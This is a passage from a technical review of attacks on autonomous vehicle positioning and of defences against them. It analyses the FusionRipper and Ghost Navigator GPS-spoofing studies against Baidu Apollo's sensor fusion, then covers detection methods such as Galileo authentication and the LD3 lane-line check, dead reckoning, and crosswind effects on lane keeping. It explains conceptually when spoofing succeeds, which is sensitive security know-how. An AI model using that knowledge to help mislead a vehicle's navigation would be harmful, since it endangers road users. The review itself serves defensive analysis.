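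The figures for local roads assume a lane 2.7 metres wide, and many real streets have wider lanes. But on the same local road, a car touches the lane line after drifting about 30 centimetres sideways, well before it leaves the road. Once a take-over has begun, extra width only delays the outcome. The average success rate in the study was still above 91% when the required deviation was ten metres.

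The researchers then tested FusionRipper on six recordings, one from Baidu and five from a South Korean dataset. They started the attack at every possible moment in each recording and counted how often the deviation passed the required distance within two minutes. In every recording, at least 97% of attempts to push the car off the road succeeded, as did at least 91.3% of attempts to push it into the wrong lane. Successful attempts took about half a minute on average.

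These are best-case figures for the attacker, because the researchers tried many settings on each recording and chose the most effective, which differed between recordings. When they had to choose the settings in advance from other drives, the success rates fell but were still high, at 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the wrong lane.

The South Korean recordings also lacked the map that Baidu's lidar matching needs, so Shen and colleagues substituted the true position for the lidar position and gave it a typical uncertainty. They argue that this made the attack harder, since a perfect lidar should correct the estimate better than a real one. That is reasonable, but only one of the six recordings had a complete set of real sensor inputs.

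The researchers also gave Baidu's system false positions with random errors of up to ten metres, rather than carefully chosen ones. The car left the road in only 3.7% of those attempts, compared with 98% with FusionRipper on the same recording. A filter that copes well with large random errors may therefore have little protection against a deliberate sequence of smaller ones.

Two other Kalman filters, both from general robotics, did much worse. Their normal errors on this recording were between one and two metres, and random false positions succeeded against them in more than 95% of attempts. Careful tuning had clearly made Baidu's system more robust, although mostly against errors that no attacker had deliberately chosen.

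A wrong estimate must also affect the steering before it moves the car. To test this step, the researchers ran Apollo's control software and adjusted the recorded sensor data to match its steering. The attack's off-road success rate was 97%, almost the same as before. They also ran the complete Apollo system in a driving simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one run and a stop sign in the other. According to the project page, *FusionRipper* (2020), the simulated car was moving at only 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace. The rest of the system did not catch the error in these runs, but they provide little evidence about a crash at normal speed.

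The tests used no broadcast spoofing signal and no real car. The study also assumes a very capable attacker, who follows the target in a vehicle with similar sensors and knows the target's position to within about 6 centimetres. If that error triples, along with the error in the stated uncertainty, the success rate of the off-road attack falls to 84.3%. The attacker must also make the receiver report an ordinary level of uncertainty. Earlier experiments had shown that moving cars can be spoofed, but Shen and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could meet all these requirements at once on a public road.

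### Acceleration and speed

Shen and colleagues found that the car's motion barely predicted a take-over. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, arguing that earlier studies assumed steady driving and so underestimated what happens when a car speeds up or turns.

Their argument starts from the prediction step. A real filter tracks much more than the sideways position. The one that Zhang and colleagues analyse has 15 quantities, covering errors in position, velocity, orientation and the IMU itself. P becomes a table of uncertainties, or matrix, and the prediction becomes

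P ← F P Fᵀ + Q

The matrix F describes how an error in one quantity spreads to the others over time, and Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns swapped. For example, a small heading error becomes a velocity error when the car accelerates, and then a position error. Acceleration appears in F, so stronger acceleration can increase the uncertainty in position, which raises the gain for satellite positions.

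Zhang and colleagues built their own fusion system and ran it on noise-free data to separate this effect from sensor noise. The gain for satellite positions rose as the car accelerated harder. They then added the same false offset at different speeds. At very low speeds, the deviation was more than 20% below the expected value. It grew with speed until roughly 15 metres per second (34 miles an hour), then levelled off at about 16% above the expected value. At constant speed, the rate of turning made little difference.

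When the researchers removed the satellite receiver's velocity readings from the fusion, the deviation was about 17% above the expected value at every acceleration. The velocity readings therefore seem to limit the deviation when the car moves slowly and steadily, and to lose this effect as it speeds up.

The disagreement with the earlier study is only partial, because Shen and colleagues also found, in a controlled test on synthetic data, that stronger acceleration increased the deviation. But acceleration didn't predict which moments in their four-minute recording were vulnerable, perhaps because differences in sensor uncertainty mattered more on that drive. Speed alone is also not enough to cause a take-over in Baidu's system, since the noise-free car in the earlier study had a worst deviation of 0.076 metres at 45 miles an hour.

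Zhang and colleagues then used these findings to time an attack, and compared it with FusionRipper on driving data from Baidu. The new method raised the success rate for forcing the car off the road from 59.5% to 82%, and for forcing it into the wrong lane from 45.5% to 73.5%. The average time to leave the road fell only from 20.2 to 16.6 seconds, but the times varied much less. FusionRipper sometimes needed almost 80 seconds, while the new method never took more than 32.

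The improvement depends heavily on the low result for FusionRipper. Both methods ran with tripled errors in the false positions, and Shen and colleagues had reported 84.3% for FusionRipper under a similar condition, slightly more than the new method achieved. The tests differed, however. Zhang and colleagues also modelled a delay in the attacker's reaction, for example, which could hurt a method that has to respond to a brief opportunity. The comparison supports the claim that motion helps an attacker choose the moment, but the gain may differ under other conditions.

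Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 100% on several combinations of software and data, but these results are less impressive than they look. Each rate comes from 100 repeated attempts at the most favourable point the researchers could find, not from 100 different road situations, and some of the datasets contained only one suitable stretch of steady driving.

The study went further than its predecessor by using a real vehicle. The researchers installed an educational version of Apollo on a small electric chassis with lidar, a satellite receiver and an IMU. They drove it on new roads inside their research institute that were not yet open to the public. When its data contained false positions, the vehicle struck the kerb both on a straight stretch and in a turn. This confirms that the error passes through a complete, working vehicle and causes a physical collision.

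For legal reasons, the researchers inserted the false positions in software instead of transmitting radio signals. The test therefore left out the hardest part of a real attack, controlling a moving receiver precisely without causing a visible fault. The vehicle could not exceed 4.5 metres per second, about 10 miles an hour. The paper gives no success rate for these drives.

The evidence about high speed is therefore mostly simulated. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues added false positions to real data from drives at 0.5 to 4.5 metres per second. Apollo's deviation grew with speed, but by little more than a tenth, with all the results between roughly 4.6 and 5.2 metres. According to the project page for *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), spoofing a fast-moving vehicle is difficult in practice, and the researchers discounted higher speeds for that reason. The paper nevertheless includes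 high-speed cruising as one of its two attack scenarios. Acceleration at low speed is better supported because the vehicle tests included it.

### Other systems and the companies' response

Both studies rely heavily on Apollo because it is the only production-grade fusion system that outsiders can easily test. Zhang and colleagues also tested an open-source system and one of their own, but all three use error-state Kalman filters. Shen and colleagues said they could not tell whether Waymo, General Motors or other companies were vulnerable, though they expected any similar Kalman filter to share the weakness in principle. They did not test other designs, such as particle filters, which track many possible positions at once.

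The result also does not apply to every kind of car. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their attack did not apply to Tesla's Autopilot, which did not use this kind of precise global position. *SoK* (2025), a review of how sensor attacks spread through automated vehicles, similarly describes satellite spoofing as leading to a wrong position, and then to a car off the road, if satellite readings dominate the fusion. The take-over effect can produce that dominance in a system that normally relies on lidar.

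Shen and colleagues told 29 companies developing or testing self-driving cars about the vulnerability. According to UCI's *Security vulnerability in self driving cars unveils Achilles heel of sensor fusion* (2020), an article from the researchers' university, 17 replied that they were investigating, and one of those was already working on a fix. The researchers had also heard that a few companies used some protection against GPS spoofing, but said such measures made an attack harder without solving the underlying problem. The article doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check which vehicles have the protection.

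Later research has focused on defences. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested a lane-marking-based defence on two open-source driving systems, in simulation and physically. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) altered satellite coordinates in recorded drives to test a detector, but did not try to reproduce the take-over effect in a production system.

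Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of the affected system before publishing them. They state that Apollo used the same fusion component from version 2.0 to version 10.0, so the weakness may have remained in the public software for years after the first study. Baidu's own robotaxis may run different software. Neither Baidu nor any company contacted in 2020 appears to have published a test of its current fusion system against a take-over.

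## Detecting bad position data and driving without it

Once a Kalman filter has accepted a false satellite position, it may reject correct lidar readings, so its outlier test is not enough on its own. Engineers can try to stop false data in the receiver, before it reaches the filter. They can also compare the filter's position with evidence that the filter didn't use. If a check raises an alarm, the vehicle has to drive without satellite positioning, at least until it can stop.

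### Signed satellite messages

Europe's Galileo system adds a digital signature to its ordinary civilian signal through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). A receiver uses a public key to check that the navigation data came from Galileo and that nobody has altered it. EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, reports in *From Testing to Operations* that public test broadcasts began in November 2021 and that the service was declared operational on 24 July 2025. According to ESA, many receivers need only new software to use it.

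On the road, OSNMA was first used in tachographs, which record truck and bus drivers' working hours. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a smart tachograph that uses the service. Tachographs play no part in steering, so this rule does not protect the position data that an automated truck uses to drive.

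OSNMA's signature covers the satellite positions in the message but not the distances to the satellites, which the receiver measures and also needs to calculate its own position. A delayed copy of a genuine signal therefore carries a valid signature but gives a wrong distance. OSNMA also does not protect against jamming, and it does not yet cover GPS messages, although EUSPA plans to add them.

A second Galileo service is meant to authenticate the distances. It encrypts a signal called E6-C so that a forger can't produce its pattern in advance. Receivers get the pattern in files that they can unlock only with keys that Galileo releases later, so a car would have to drive on an unconfirmed position for a short time. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) says that testing began on some satellites on 3 December 2025 and that the whole constellation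 is due to follow within 2026.

### Power, clock and direction

A receiver can also look for signs that a signal did not come from a satellite. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) list signal power, clock behaviour and direction of arrival among the usual checks. They note that such checks may depend on access to the receiver's internal data and on assumptions about the attack.

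False GPS signals are often stronger than real ones, so a sudden rise in received power may be a sign of spoofing. Power also rises when a car drives out from under trees, so the alarm limit has to be set above that ordinary rise. A false signal only slightly stronger than the real one can then stay below the limit.

The clock check relies on the receiver's clock error, which normally drifts at a steady rate. A nearby transmitter that is not synchronized with the satellites makes the error jump, but a mismatch that builds up slowly can look like normal drift.

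A receiver can detect spoofing by measuring the direction its signals come from. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, whereas those from a single spoofing transmitter all arrive from one direction. An attacker can't hide this by changing what the signals contain. However, the receiver needs several antennas to measure direction, and reflections from buildings can distort the measurement. The simplest version of this check also assumes that all the false signals come from one place.

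*GPS-IDS* (Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues, 2024) describes another scheme, in which neighbouring cars exchange their measured satellite distances and look for suspiciously similar values, since a spoofer may send them all the same signals. This would not help a truck alone on a highway.

### Comparing the position with the lane lines

LD3, the lane-marking defence in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, checks the fused position instead of the raw satellite position. Satellite positions are noisy even on a good day, so a check on them would raise many false alarms. LD3 repeats these steps each time the camera detects the lane lines, about 20 times a second:

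1. It looks up the filter's position on the map and calculates how far the vehicle should be from the centre of its lane. Call this D(filter).
2. It measures the same distance from the lane lines in the camera image. Call this D(camera). If a line is missing or looks wrong, it uses the lane width from the map to correct the measurement.
3. It adds the disagreement to a running total, after subtracting a fixed allowance k:

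S(i) = max(0, S(i−1) + |D(filter) − D(camera)| − k)

4. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit T.

The researchers set k to 0.6 metres and T to 0.1 metres. A disagreement of half a metre never raises the total above zero, however long it lasts. A disagreement of 0.62 metres adds 2 centimetres with each reading and triggers the alarm at the sixth, after about 0.3 seconds. A disagreement of 0.75 metres triggers it at the first reading.

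In tests on recorded drives from South Korea, LD3 detected all 562 simulated attacks and raised no false alarms. The result was the same on a 25-kilometre night drive.

The 562 attacks came from only four drives, however, because the researchers started a new attack at each successive moment. With 95% confidence, zero false alarms in 562 independent tests would rule out a rate above about 0.5%, but zero in four independent drives is consistent with a rate as high as 53% per drive. The settings also came from the same data. The filter and the camera never disagreed by as much as 0.6 metres in normal driving on these roads, so an allowance of that size could not produce a false alarm there.

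Snow was on the road in 170 of the 562 cases, but *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* lists 170 cases for one of the four drives, so all the snow probably comes from that drive. We can't tell from this result how LD3 performs when snow hides the lines completely, or when the camera mistakes the edge of a ploughed strip for a line. The researchers left out roads without markings, where LD3 switches itself off. They found that only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts (0.8%) succeeded in such places, but this depends on the mix of roads in the recordings. LD3 would give little protection to a vehicle that mostly drives on unmarked roads.

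Another problem with the recorded drives is that the cars in them had not responded to any attack, so the researchers modelled the response. They kept the filter's false deviation and moved the camera's measurement by the same distance in the opposite direction, which appears to count the error twice. When a car is steering itself, the controller holds the filter's position near the lane centre, so the filter and camera disagree by roughly the car's real displacement. The alarm might then come at about 0.7 metres instead of the 0.36 metres in the study's worked example. In simulations where the software did steer, the largest deviation averaged between 0.43 and 0.69 metres, depending on the road, and the car still stopped inside its lane.

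An attacker who knew the alarm's settings could try to stay below its limit. The researchers calculate that this attacker could push the car 0.7 metres off centre, or up to 1.29 metres when the camera's error was unusually large. Neither shift would take a car off the roads in their recordings, but the larger one could on the narrowest local roads, where 0.895 metres is enough.

### Comparing the position with the vehicle's motion

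Other detectors need no lane lines because they check whether the GPS positions fit the vehicle's motion. GPS-IDS, from Abrar and colleagues, uses a bicycle model, which treats the vehicle as having one front and one rear wheel and calculates its sideways motion from the steering angle. A trained classifier then uses 14 quantities, including position, speed, steering and the number of satellites, to label each moment as normal or abnormal.

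The detector was tested with real false signals on a one-tenth-scale truck. Its best version had an average F1 score of 94.4%, which is high only if most alarms are real and the detector catches most attacks. It raised the alarm 10 seconds after an attack began, compared with 23 seconds for the vehicle's existing Kalman-filter check. Ten seconds is still slow, since the most aggressive attack in the LD3 study moved the estimated position 2 metres sideways in that time.

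Motion models are harder to apply to full-sized cars. SAVIOR, a motion-based detector designed for drones and small rovers, did only slightly better than random guessing when adapted for cars in the LD3 study. On one winding local drive, its bicycle model was off by an average of 1.08 metres within a second, more than the error it would have to detect.

Sabir and colleagues use a simpler comparison. Their detector calculates the vehicle's movement between two readings in two ways, from the satellite positions and from the vehicle's speed and heading. It then computes the difference between the two results, how fast that difference is changing, and whether the change is speeding up. A neural network estimates the probability of spoofing from the last ten readings.

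On held-out data from the main test site, the detector had an F1 score of 95.4%, missed 4.3% of the spoofed moments and raised false alarms in 0.86% of the normal ones. The researchers then tested it, without retraining, in a park a few miles away where trees partly blocked the satellites. It missed almost no attacks there, but false alarms rose to 12.6% because the detector, trained under open sky, classified ordinary poor reception as spoofing.

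The paper's title mentions gradual spoofing, but the data come from the same small truck that Abrar and colleagues used, and in the plotted attack its recorded speed jumped to 80 metres per second, which is not gradual. A false position that drifts one metre over 20 seconds changes by only 5 centimetres per second, which normal noise can easily hide. Lane lines are more useful here because they reveal the total error, however slowly it built up.

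### False alarms across a fleet

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips, attackers target ten of them, and the detector makes one decision per trip with the error rates from the published tests. The ten is illustrative, since nobody has measured the true figure.

| Detector and test | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
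|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrar and colleagues, chosen threshold | 0.21% | 2,100 | about 10 | 1 in 210 |
| Sabir and colleagues, main site | 0.86% | 8,600 | 9.6 | 1 in 900 |
| Sabir and colleagues, new site | 12.6% | 126,000 | about 10 | 1 in 12,600 |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 trips. No test described here is large enough to show a rate that low. The 0.21% in the first row comes from a single mistake in roughly 480 normal readings.

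Assuming one decision per trip also understates how often the detectors would raise false alarms. With one decision a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.86% means a false alarm about every two minutes on average, although in practice many would come in clusters.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* that raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector react later and miss more attacks. Abrar and colleagues argue that missed attacks are more dangerous than false alarms and should take priority. This is true of a single event but may not be true of a fleet, which makes about 900 unnecessary emergency stops for each attack it catches at the main-site rates in the table. Stopping at every alarm reduces the total harm only if a missed attack is more than about 900 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop.

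A better design would match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm could make the vehicle ignore satellite data for a few seconds, which does very little harm while the lidar and camera work well. The vehicle would stop only if other evidence also showed that its position was wrong.

### How long dead reckoning lasts

After rejecting the satellites, a vehicle can calculate its position from its last known position and its measured motion. This is called dead reckoning. If the IMU's sideways acceleration is wrong by a constant amount b, and nothing corrects it, the position error after t seconds is

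error = ½ b t²

If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the error is 0.5 metres after 10 seconds. It reaches 0.895 metres, enough for the vehicle to leave the narrowest local road, after about 13 seconds. At 65 miles an hour, the vehicle covers nearly 400 metres in that time. An error of 0.06 degrees in the system's estimate of the road's sideways tilt would have the same effect. Because the position error grows with the square of time, an IMU with a hundredth of the bias takes only ten times as long to reach the same error.

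This calculation assumes that the vehicle starts with a correct position, speed and heading, which may not be true after an attack. With a heading error of half a degree at 65 miles an hour, the sideways error reaches 0.895 metres in about 3.5 seconds. The system therefore needs to discard the corrupted estimate as well as stop using the satellite signals.

Other sensors lengthen the time a car can drive without GPS. Wheel-speed sensors measure speed directly, so the position error along the road grows with distance travelled instead of with the square of time. Wheels barely slide sideways in normal driving, and the filter can use this to limit sideways drift. Neither method removes an error in heading, and both become less reliable on ice.

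Lane lines correct the car's sideways position. When Chen and colleagues' detector rejects GPS, their system combines the IMU and wheel speeds with lane lines from a camera and a detailed map. This defence reduced the average position error from 2.9 metres to about 0.3 metres on real driving data with simulated attacks, and from 4.8 metres to 0.36 metres in a driving simulator. An error of 0.3 metres keeps a car on the road, but on the narrowest roads it is about enough for the car to touch a lane line.

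A vehicle can learn little from lane lines about how far along the road it is, so it could still miss a turn or misjudge where a stop line is. Landmarks can provide this information. *Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation* (Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recognises intersections with a camera and matches them to a map. In city tests with degraded satellite signals, it reduced position errors by 85% compared with satellite navigation alone. However, it can correct its position estimate only at intersections, and the estimate drifts between them.

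Lidar map matching corrects the position in every direction, several times a second. As long as the scan matches the map, dead reckoning only has to cover the fraction of a second between corrections, and the vehicle can in principle continue without satellites indefinitely. Heavy rain, snow or an outdated map can make the match fail. If the attack caused the filter to reject correct lidar readings, the filter must also start accepting them again.

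### When stopping in the lane is a hazard

LD3 responds to an alarm by stopping in the current lane, because pulling over requires a reliable position for longer. The vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so stopping from the tests' average highway speed of just over 27 metres per second takes about seven seconds and more than 90 metres. Dead reckoning with the bias above would drift by about 25 centimetres in that time, so it could guide the vehicle to a stop if it started from a correct estimate.

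A vehicle that brakes but keeps steering by the false position can still be pushed off the road. This happened in more than 75% of the attacks on one of the highway drives, even though LD3 had detected them. The full version of LD3 steers by a mixture of the camera's and the filter's positions, giving less weight to whichever has recently strayed farther from the lane centre. None of the 562 attacks succeeded against this version. Four pushed the car over a lane line, but it was back inside its lane when it stopped.

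This weighting also guards against attacks on the camera, because LD3 doesn't automatically favor the camera when the two sources disagree. In simulated attacks with misleading patterns on the road surface, the car stayed in its lane. An attacker who compromised both sources at once could defeat the check. The researchers consider such an attack very hard to coordinate but did not test it.

In a further test in a parking lot, LD3 stopped a car-sized vehicle within 10 centimetres of the lane centre. The vehicle drove at no more than 4 metres per second. The software took the lane lines from the map and the vehicle's true position instead of detecting them with a camera, so the test supports the stopping method but not the camera check.

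The LD3 paper calls stopping in the lane "not ideal" but argues that it should not cause a collision if the driver behind keeps a safe distance, which many drivers don't do. A truck stopped just beyond a bend or in fog is dangerous even to careful drivers, and one stopped on a railway crossing could be hit by a train. Regional jamming could also stop many automated vehicles at once and block the road for ambulances. In these situations, a vehicle with working lidar or clear lane lines is probably safer if it slows down and continues to a better place to stop.

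Stopping may also be what an attacker wants. A cargo thief doesn't need to steer a driverless truck off the road if a crude false signal makes it stop somewhere quiet. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) raises the same objection for drones. If they respond to every attack by landing, they may come down in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands. The paper's system learns to continue the mission within set limits on height, area and distance from obstacles, and it recovered from 92% of attacks on drones and small rovers. Those vehicles often have metres of room for error, while a truck in its lane has well under a metre.

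## How crosswind and turbulence push a vehicle off its path

A crosswind, unlike a false satellite position, causes a drift that the ADS can measure and steer against. But steering takes time, and a vehicle that does not respond to a strong gust can leave its lane within a few seconds.

### Side force and yaw

The sideways force of the wind on a vehicle is

F = ½ ρ A C V²

Here ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), A is the vehicle's frontal area, and V is the speed of the air relative to the vehicle. The side-force coefficient C depends on the vehicle's shape and on the angle at which the air meets it.

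A car driving at 30 metres per second (67 mph) in a crosswind of 16 metres per second (36 mph) meets the air at 34 metres per second, 28 degrees off its nose. In a Loughborough University study, *The importance of unsteady aerodynamics to road vehicle dynamics*, Fuller, Best and colleagues measured the side force coefficient of a simplified car model in a wind tunnel. It rose by about 0.028 per degree, which gives 0.79 at this angle. For a car with a frontal area of 2.2 square metres, the side force is about 1,200 newtons, roughly the weight of 120 kilograms.

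The side force also increases with driving speed. As a car speeds up, the air meets it more nearly head-on, which lowers the side-force coefficient C, but the square of the relative air speed, V², grows by more. In the Chalmers University of Technology thesis *Driving stability of passenger vehicles under crosswinds*, Brandt (2021) calculates that doubling the driving speed almost doubles the side force in the same crosswind. Slowing down reduces this force and also lets the tyres damp the car's turning more.

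*Investigation of Driving Safety on Desert Highways Under Crosswind Direction Disturbances* (2025) simulated two SUVs travelling at 100 kilometres an hour in a wind of 17.1 metres per second. The wind moved them farthest when it blew 30 degrees away from perpendicular to the road, rather than straight across it. This is consistent with a wind that comes partly from the front, which increases the speed of the air over the car.

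The wind also exerts a turning effect on the vehicle, called a yaw moment. In the Loughborough measurements, more than two-thirds of the side force acted at the front axle, so the wind turned the nose downwind. The car then drives off in the new direction, even if the sideways push is small.

### Why tall, light trailers suffer most

The side force grows with the area the wind can push on. A box trailer has a very large side area, which is the same whether the trailer is full or empty. Because a heavier vehicle resists the force more, a given force accelerates an empty 15-tonne truck 2.4 times as strongly as a loaded 36-tonne one. The empty truck's tyres also carry less weight, so they produce less sideways force to resist the wind.

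Wind pushes on a tall trailer well above the road and can tip the vehicle over. *Impact of crosswinds and truck weight on rollover propensity*, a simulation study of trucks on curves, found a 76% higher chance of rollover in a 40 mph wind than in a 20 mph wind.

A trailer can also swing out while the towing vehicle stays centred in its lane, so the towing vehicle's position does not reveal the sway. If a 16-metre trailer sits at one degree to the towing vehicle's path, its rear end is 28 centimetres off to the side. *Model-Based Trailer-Sway Suppression for Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes a controller that infers the trailer's angle and rate of turn from sensors on the towing vehicle, so the trailer needs none. It also cites a truck-industry representative who said that even major trucking companies still struggle with sudden sway caused by wind or bumpy roads. This is one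 person's account, but it suggests the problem is not solved.

### Steady wind, gusts and turbulence

Steady wind stays roughly constant over minutes. A gust is a change that lasts a few seconds, and turbulence is the continuous irregular variation around the average. Simulations usually add random variation to a constant wind. *Robust Longitudinal-lateral Look-ahead Pursuit Path-Following Control* (2025), a paper on aircraft, does this with two standard models of turbulence. The Dryden model passes random noise through a simple filter, so the wind it produces varies mostly slowly, as real wind does. The von Kármán model uses a more complicated formula for how the wind's energy is spread over large and small gusts, and it usually fits measurements better. According to Brandt, it agrees well with measurements of the wind that road vehicles meet.

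These models describe open air, but roads have edges, gaps and other traffic. Brandt cites a review for the claim that most gusts reach a vehicle because it drives into different wind, rather than because the wind itself changes. A truck leaving a sheltered cutting for an exposed bridge may meet the full crosswind within its own length. A vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second past a 40-metre gap in a row of trees meets a gust lasting about 1.3 seconds.

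When a car passes a truck in a crosswind, the side force on the car drops and then returns. A car that has been steering slightly into the wind enters the truck's shelter, and the wind stops pushing it. Its steering angle then carries it towards the truck until the controller corrects it. When the car comes out in front of the truck, the wind pushes it again.

In any of these cases the wind reaches the front of the vehicle before the rear, which briefly increases the yaw moment. Fuller and colleagues found an increase of up to 7%, but it changed the car's path by only a few millimetres because it lasted about a tenth of a second. They note that the delay would be much longer when overtaking a vehicle at a similar speed, a case they did not test.

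### How far a gust moves a car

Suppose a side force of 1,200 newtons acts on a 1,500-kilogram car. If we treat the car as a point that slides freely, it accelerates sideways at 1,200 / 1,500 = 0.8 metres per second squared. After one second it has drifted ½ × 0.8 × 1² = 0.4 metres.

But cars don't slide freely, because their tyres grip the road. The bicycle model, with its one front and one rear wheel, can take this into account by including the forces from the tyres:

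m (dv/dt + U·r) = T(front) + T(rear) + F

I · dr/dt = a·T(front) − b·T(rear) + d·F

The first line describes sideways motion and the second describes turning. The car has mass m, rotational inertia I, forward speed U, sideways speed v and rate of turn r. The front axle is a distance a ahead of the centre of mass, and the rear axle is a distance b behind it. The wind force F acts a distance d ahead of the centre of mass.

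T(front) and T(rear) are the sideways forces from the tyres. A tyre produces such a force when it rolls at a slight angle to the direction it points, called the slip angle:

T(front) = C(front) · [δ − (v + a·r)/U]

T(rear) = −C(rear) · (v − b·r)/U

δ is the steering angle of the front wheels, and C(front) and C(rear) measure the stiffness of the tyres. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal-Motion-Aware Lateral Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, list values for a Lincoln MKZ. Each axle produces nearly 7,000 newtons per degree of slip, so a slip angle of less than a tenth of a degree is enough to balance 1,200 newtons.

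The table assumes those tyres and dimensions, a mass of 1,500 kilograms, a speed of 30 metres per second and steering held straight. In the last column, the wind force acts 0.4 metres ahead of the centre of mass, about where the Loughborough coefficients would put it on this car.

| Time after the wind starts | Drift of a point mass | Bicycle model, wind acts at the centre of mass | Bicycle model, wind acts 0.4 m ahead |
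|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.40 m | 0.07 m | 0.17 m |
| 2 s | 1.60 m | 0.22 m | 0.66 m |
| 3 s | 3.60 m | 0.44 m | 1.48 m |

The tyres remove most of the drift that the point-mass estimate predicts. Most of the remaining drift, shown in the last column, comes from the car turning and grows roughly with the square of time. Without any correction, the car would drift 0.895 metres in about 2.3 seconds, enough to take it off the narrowest local road.

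The desert-highway study also held the steering straight, and its results were of similar magnitude. At the least stable wind angle, its SUVs reached the first set of safety thresholds within 0.75 seconds and the more dangerous set by 2.25 seconds. A layer of sand on the road made little difference.

The bicycle model is too simple for fast gusts. When Brandt compared it with a detailed model of an SUV, the bicycle model responded too slowly and by the wrong amount. A version that included body roll, the effect of load on the tyres and the small steering movements of the suspension matched the detailed model well. The table is therefore best read as an estimate for a constant push.

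### Slow changes in the wind matter most

Fuller and colleagues tested which parts of a varying wind affect a car's path. They simulated a car and driver travelling at 30 metres per second in a crosswind that averaged 4.3 metres per second and varied according to the Dryden turbulence model. In a constant wind of the same average speed, the car settled 0.08 metres off its line. In the varying wind, its position differed from this by up to 0.22 metres. Adding rapid fluctuations in the side force, like those that the airflow around the car itself produces, changed its position by at most 0.05 metres.

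Most of the energy in the simulated wind was at frequencies below one cycle per second. Faster changes in the wind average out before a heavy car can respond. The study concludes that these faster changes make the ride noisier and less refined but hardly affect handling.

Brandt's experiments on a test track suggest that gusts lasting about a second or longer are important. Three experienced drivers took an SUV along the straights at 140 to 185 kilometres an hour, holding the steering wheel still and pressing a button whenever the car felt unstable. Over 407 runs and 448 kilometres, they pressed it 255 times. About half of the presses came when the crosswind changed by at least 5.5 metres per second within three seconds, although such changes made up only 14% of the data. Another 16% came when the wind changed little, so gusts were not the only cause.

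The drivers judged how the car felt rather than how far it moved, so the experiment gives no limit for lane keeping. Its wind data are more useful to a developer. In a standard crosswind test, the car drives at 100 kilometres an hour past fans that blow at 20 metres per second, so the air meets it at about 36 degrees. Brandt cites road measurements in which the typical angle was only 2 to 10 degrees. Passing the fan test shows that a car can handle an extreme gust, but the test includes none of the slow, irregular variation of an ordinary windy drive.

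### Correcting the drift by feedback

The simplest response is feedback, which means waiting until the vehicle deviates and then steering back. It needs no information about the wind. In the example above, the car is only about 5 centimetres off its line after half a second but is already moving sideways at 17 centimetres per second. A controller that also uses heading and rate of turn can therefore react sooner than one that uses position alone.

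A controller that steers only in proportion to the error never completely removes a steady drift, because it would stop steering if the error reached zero. That is why the simulated car at Loughborough settled 0.08 metres to one side. An integral term, which increases the steering for as long as any error remains, removes the offset but takes time to build up. When the wind suddenly stops, the accumulated steering pushes the vehicle the other way.

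Delay limits how strongly the controller can react. If the wind pushes left for half a second and then right for half a second, a correction that arrives half a second late pushes in the same direction as the wind and makes the deviation worse. Human drivers have this problem too, and Brandt cites research showing that they can amplify a car's response to winds that vary between 0.5 and 2 times a second. In Loughborough's simulation of an extreme two-second gust, the driver's own steering caused the largest deviation after the gust had passed.

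A computer reacts faster than a person, but the steering mechanism may still be slow. *Lateral Control of a Commercial Vehicle Using Feedback Augmented Disturbance Observer* (2022) describes a delay in the hydraulic steering of commercial vehicles. Engineers can test how much delay a controller tolerates. In *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025), Zhang, Tao and colleagues define a drone's delay margin as the longest control delay at which it can finish its route within a set position error. The same measure would suit a truck, but the permitted error would be much smaller.

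The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a common way to choose the strength of the feedback. It minimises

J = Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀYu)

where x lists the errors in position and heading and their rates of change, and u is the steering. The engineer chooses the weights Q and Y. A larger Q gives tighter tracking, while a larger Y gives gentler steering.

*Stability Analysis of Lane-Keeping Assistance System for Trucks under Crosswind Conditions* (2023) tested an LQR controller with hardware in the loop, using a real steering column and motor connected to a simulated truck. The truck drove at 80 kilometres an hour and met a crosswind of 40 kilometres an hour for two seconds as it entered a bend. The steering angle peaked at 30 degrees with the controller and at 40 degrees without it. After the wind stopped, the steering settled within about a second with the controller, while the truck without it kept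 oscillating.

This shows that the controller steadies the steering, but not how well it keeps the truck in its lane. The paper reports the truck's distance from its line only for a run without wind, where the error stayed within millimetres. The road was 10 metres wide, and the wind switched on and off instead of varying. The controller's feedforward term responds to the curve of the road, not to the wind. Friction and the motor's response time made the real steering lag slightly behind its commands. The researchers call for tests on an actual truck.

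Another option is predictive control, which repeatedly uses a model of the vehicle to calculate the best steering for the next few moments. *Coordinated PSO-PID based longitudinal control with LPV-MPC based lateral control* (2025) simulated it in changing winds and reported good tracking, but the mean squared position error in its harder test was 0.32. If that is in square metres, the typical error was about 57 centimetres, enough to take a car over the line of a narrow lane.

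### Inferring the force from the motion

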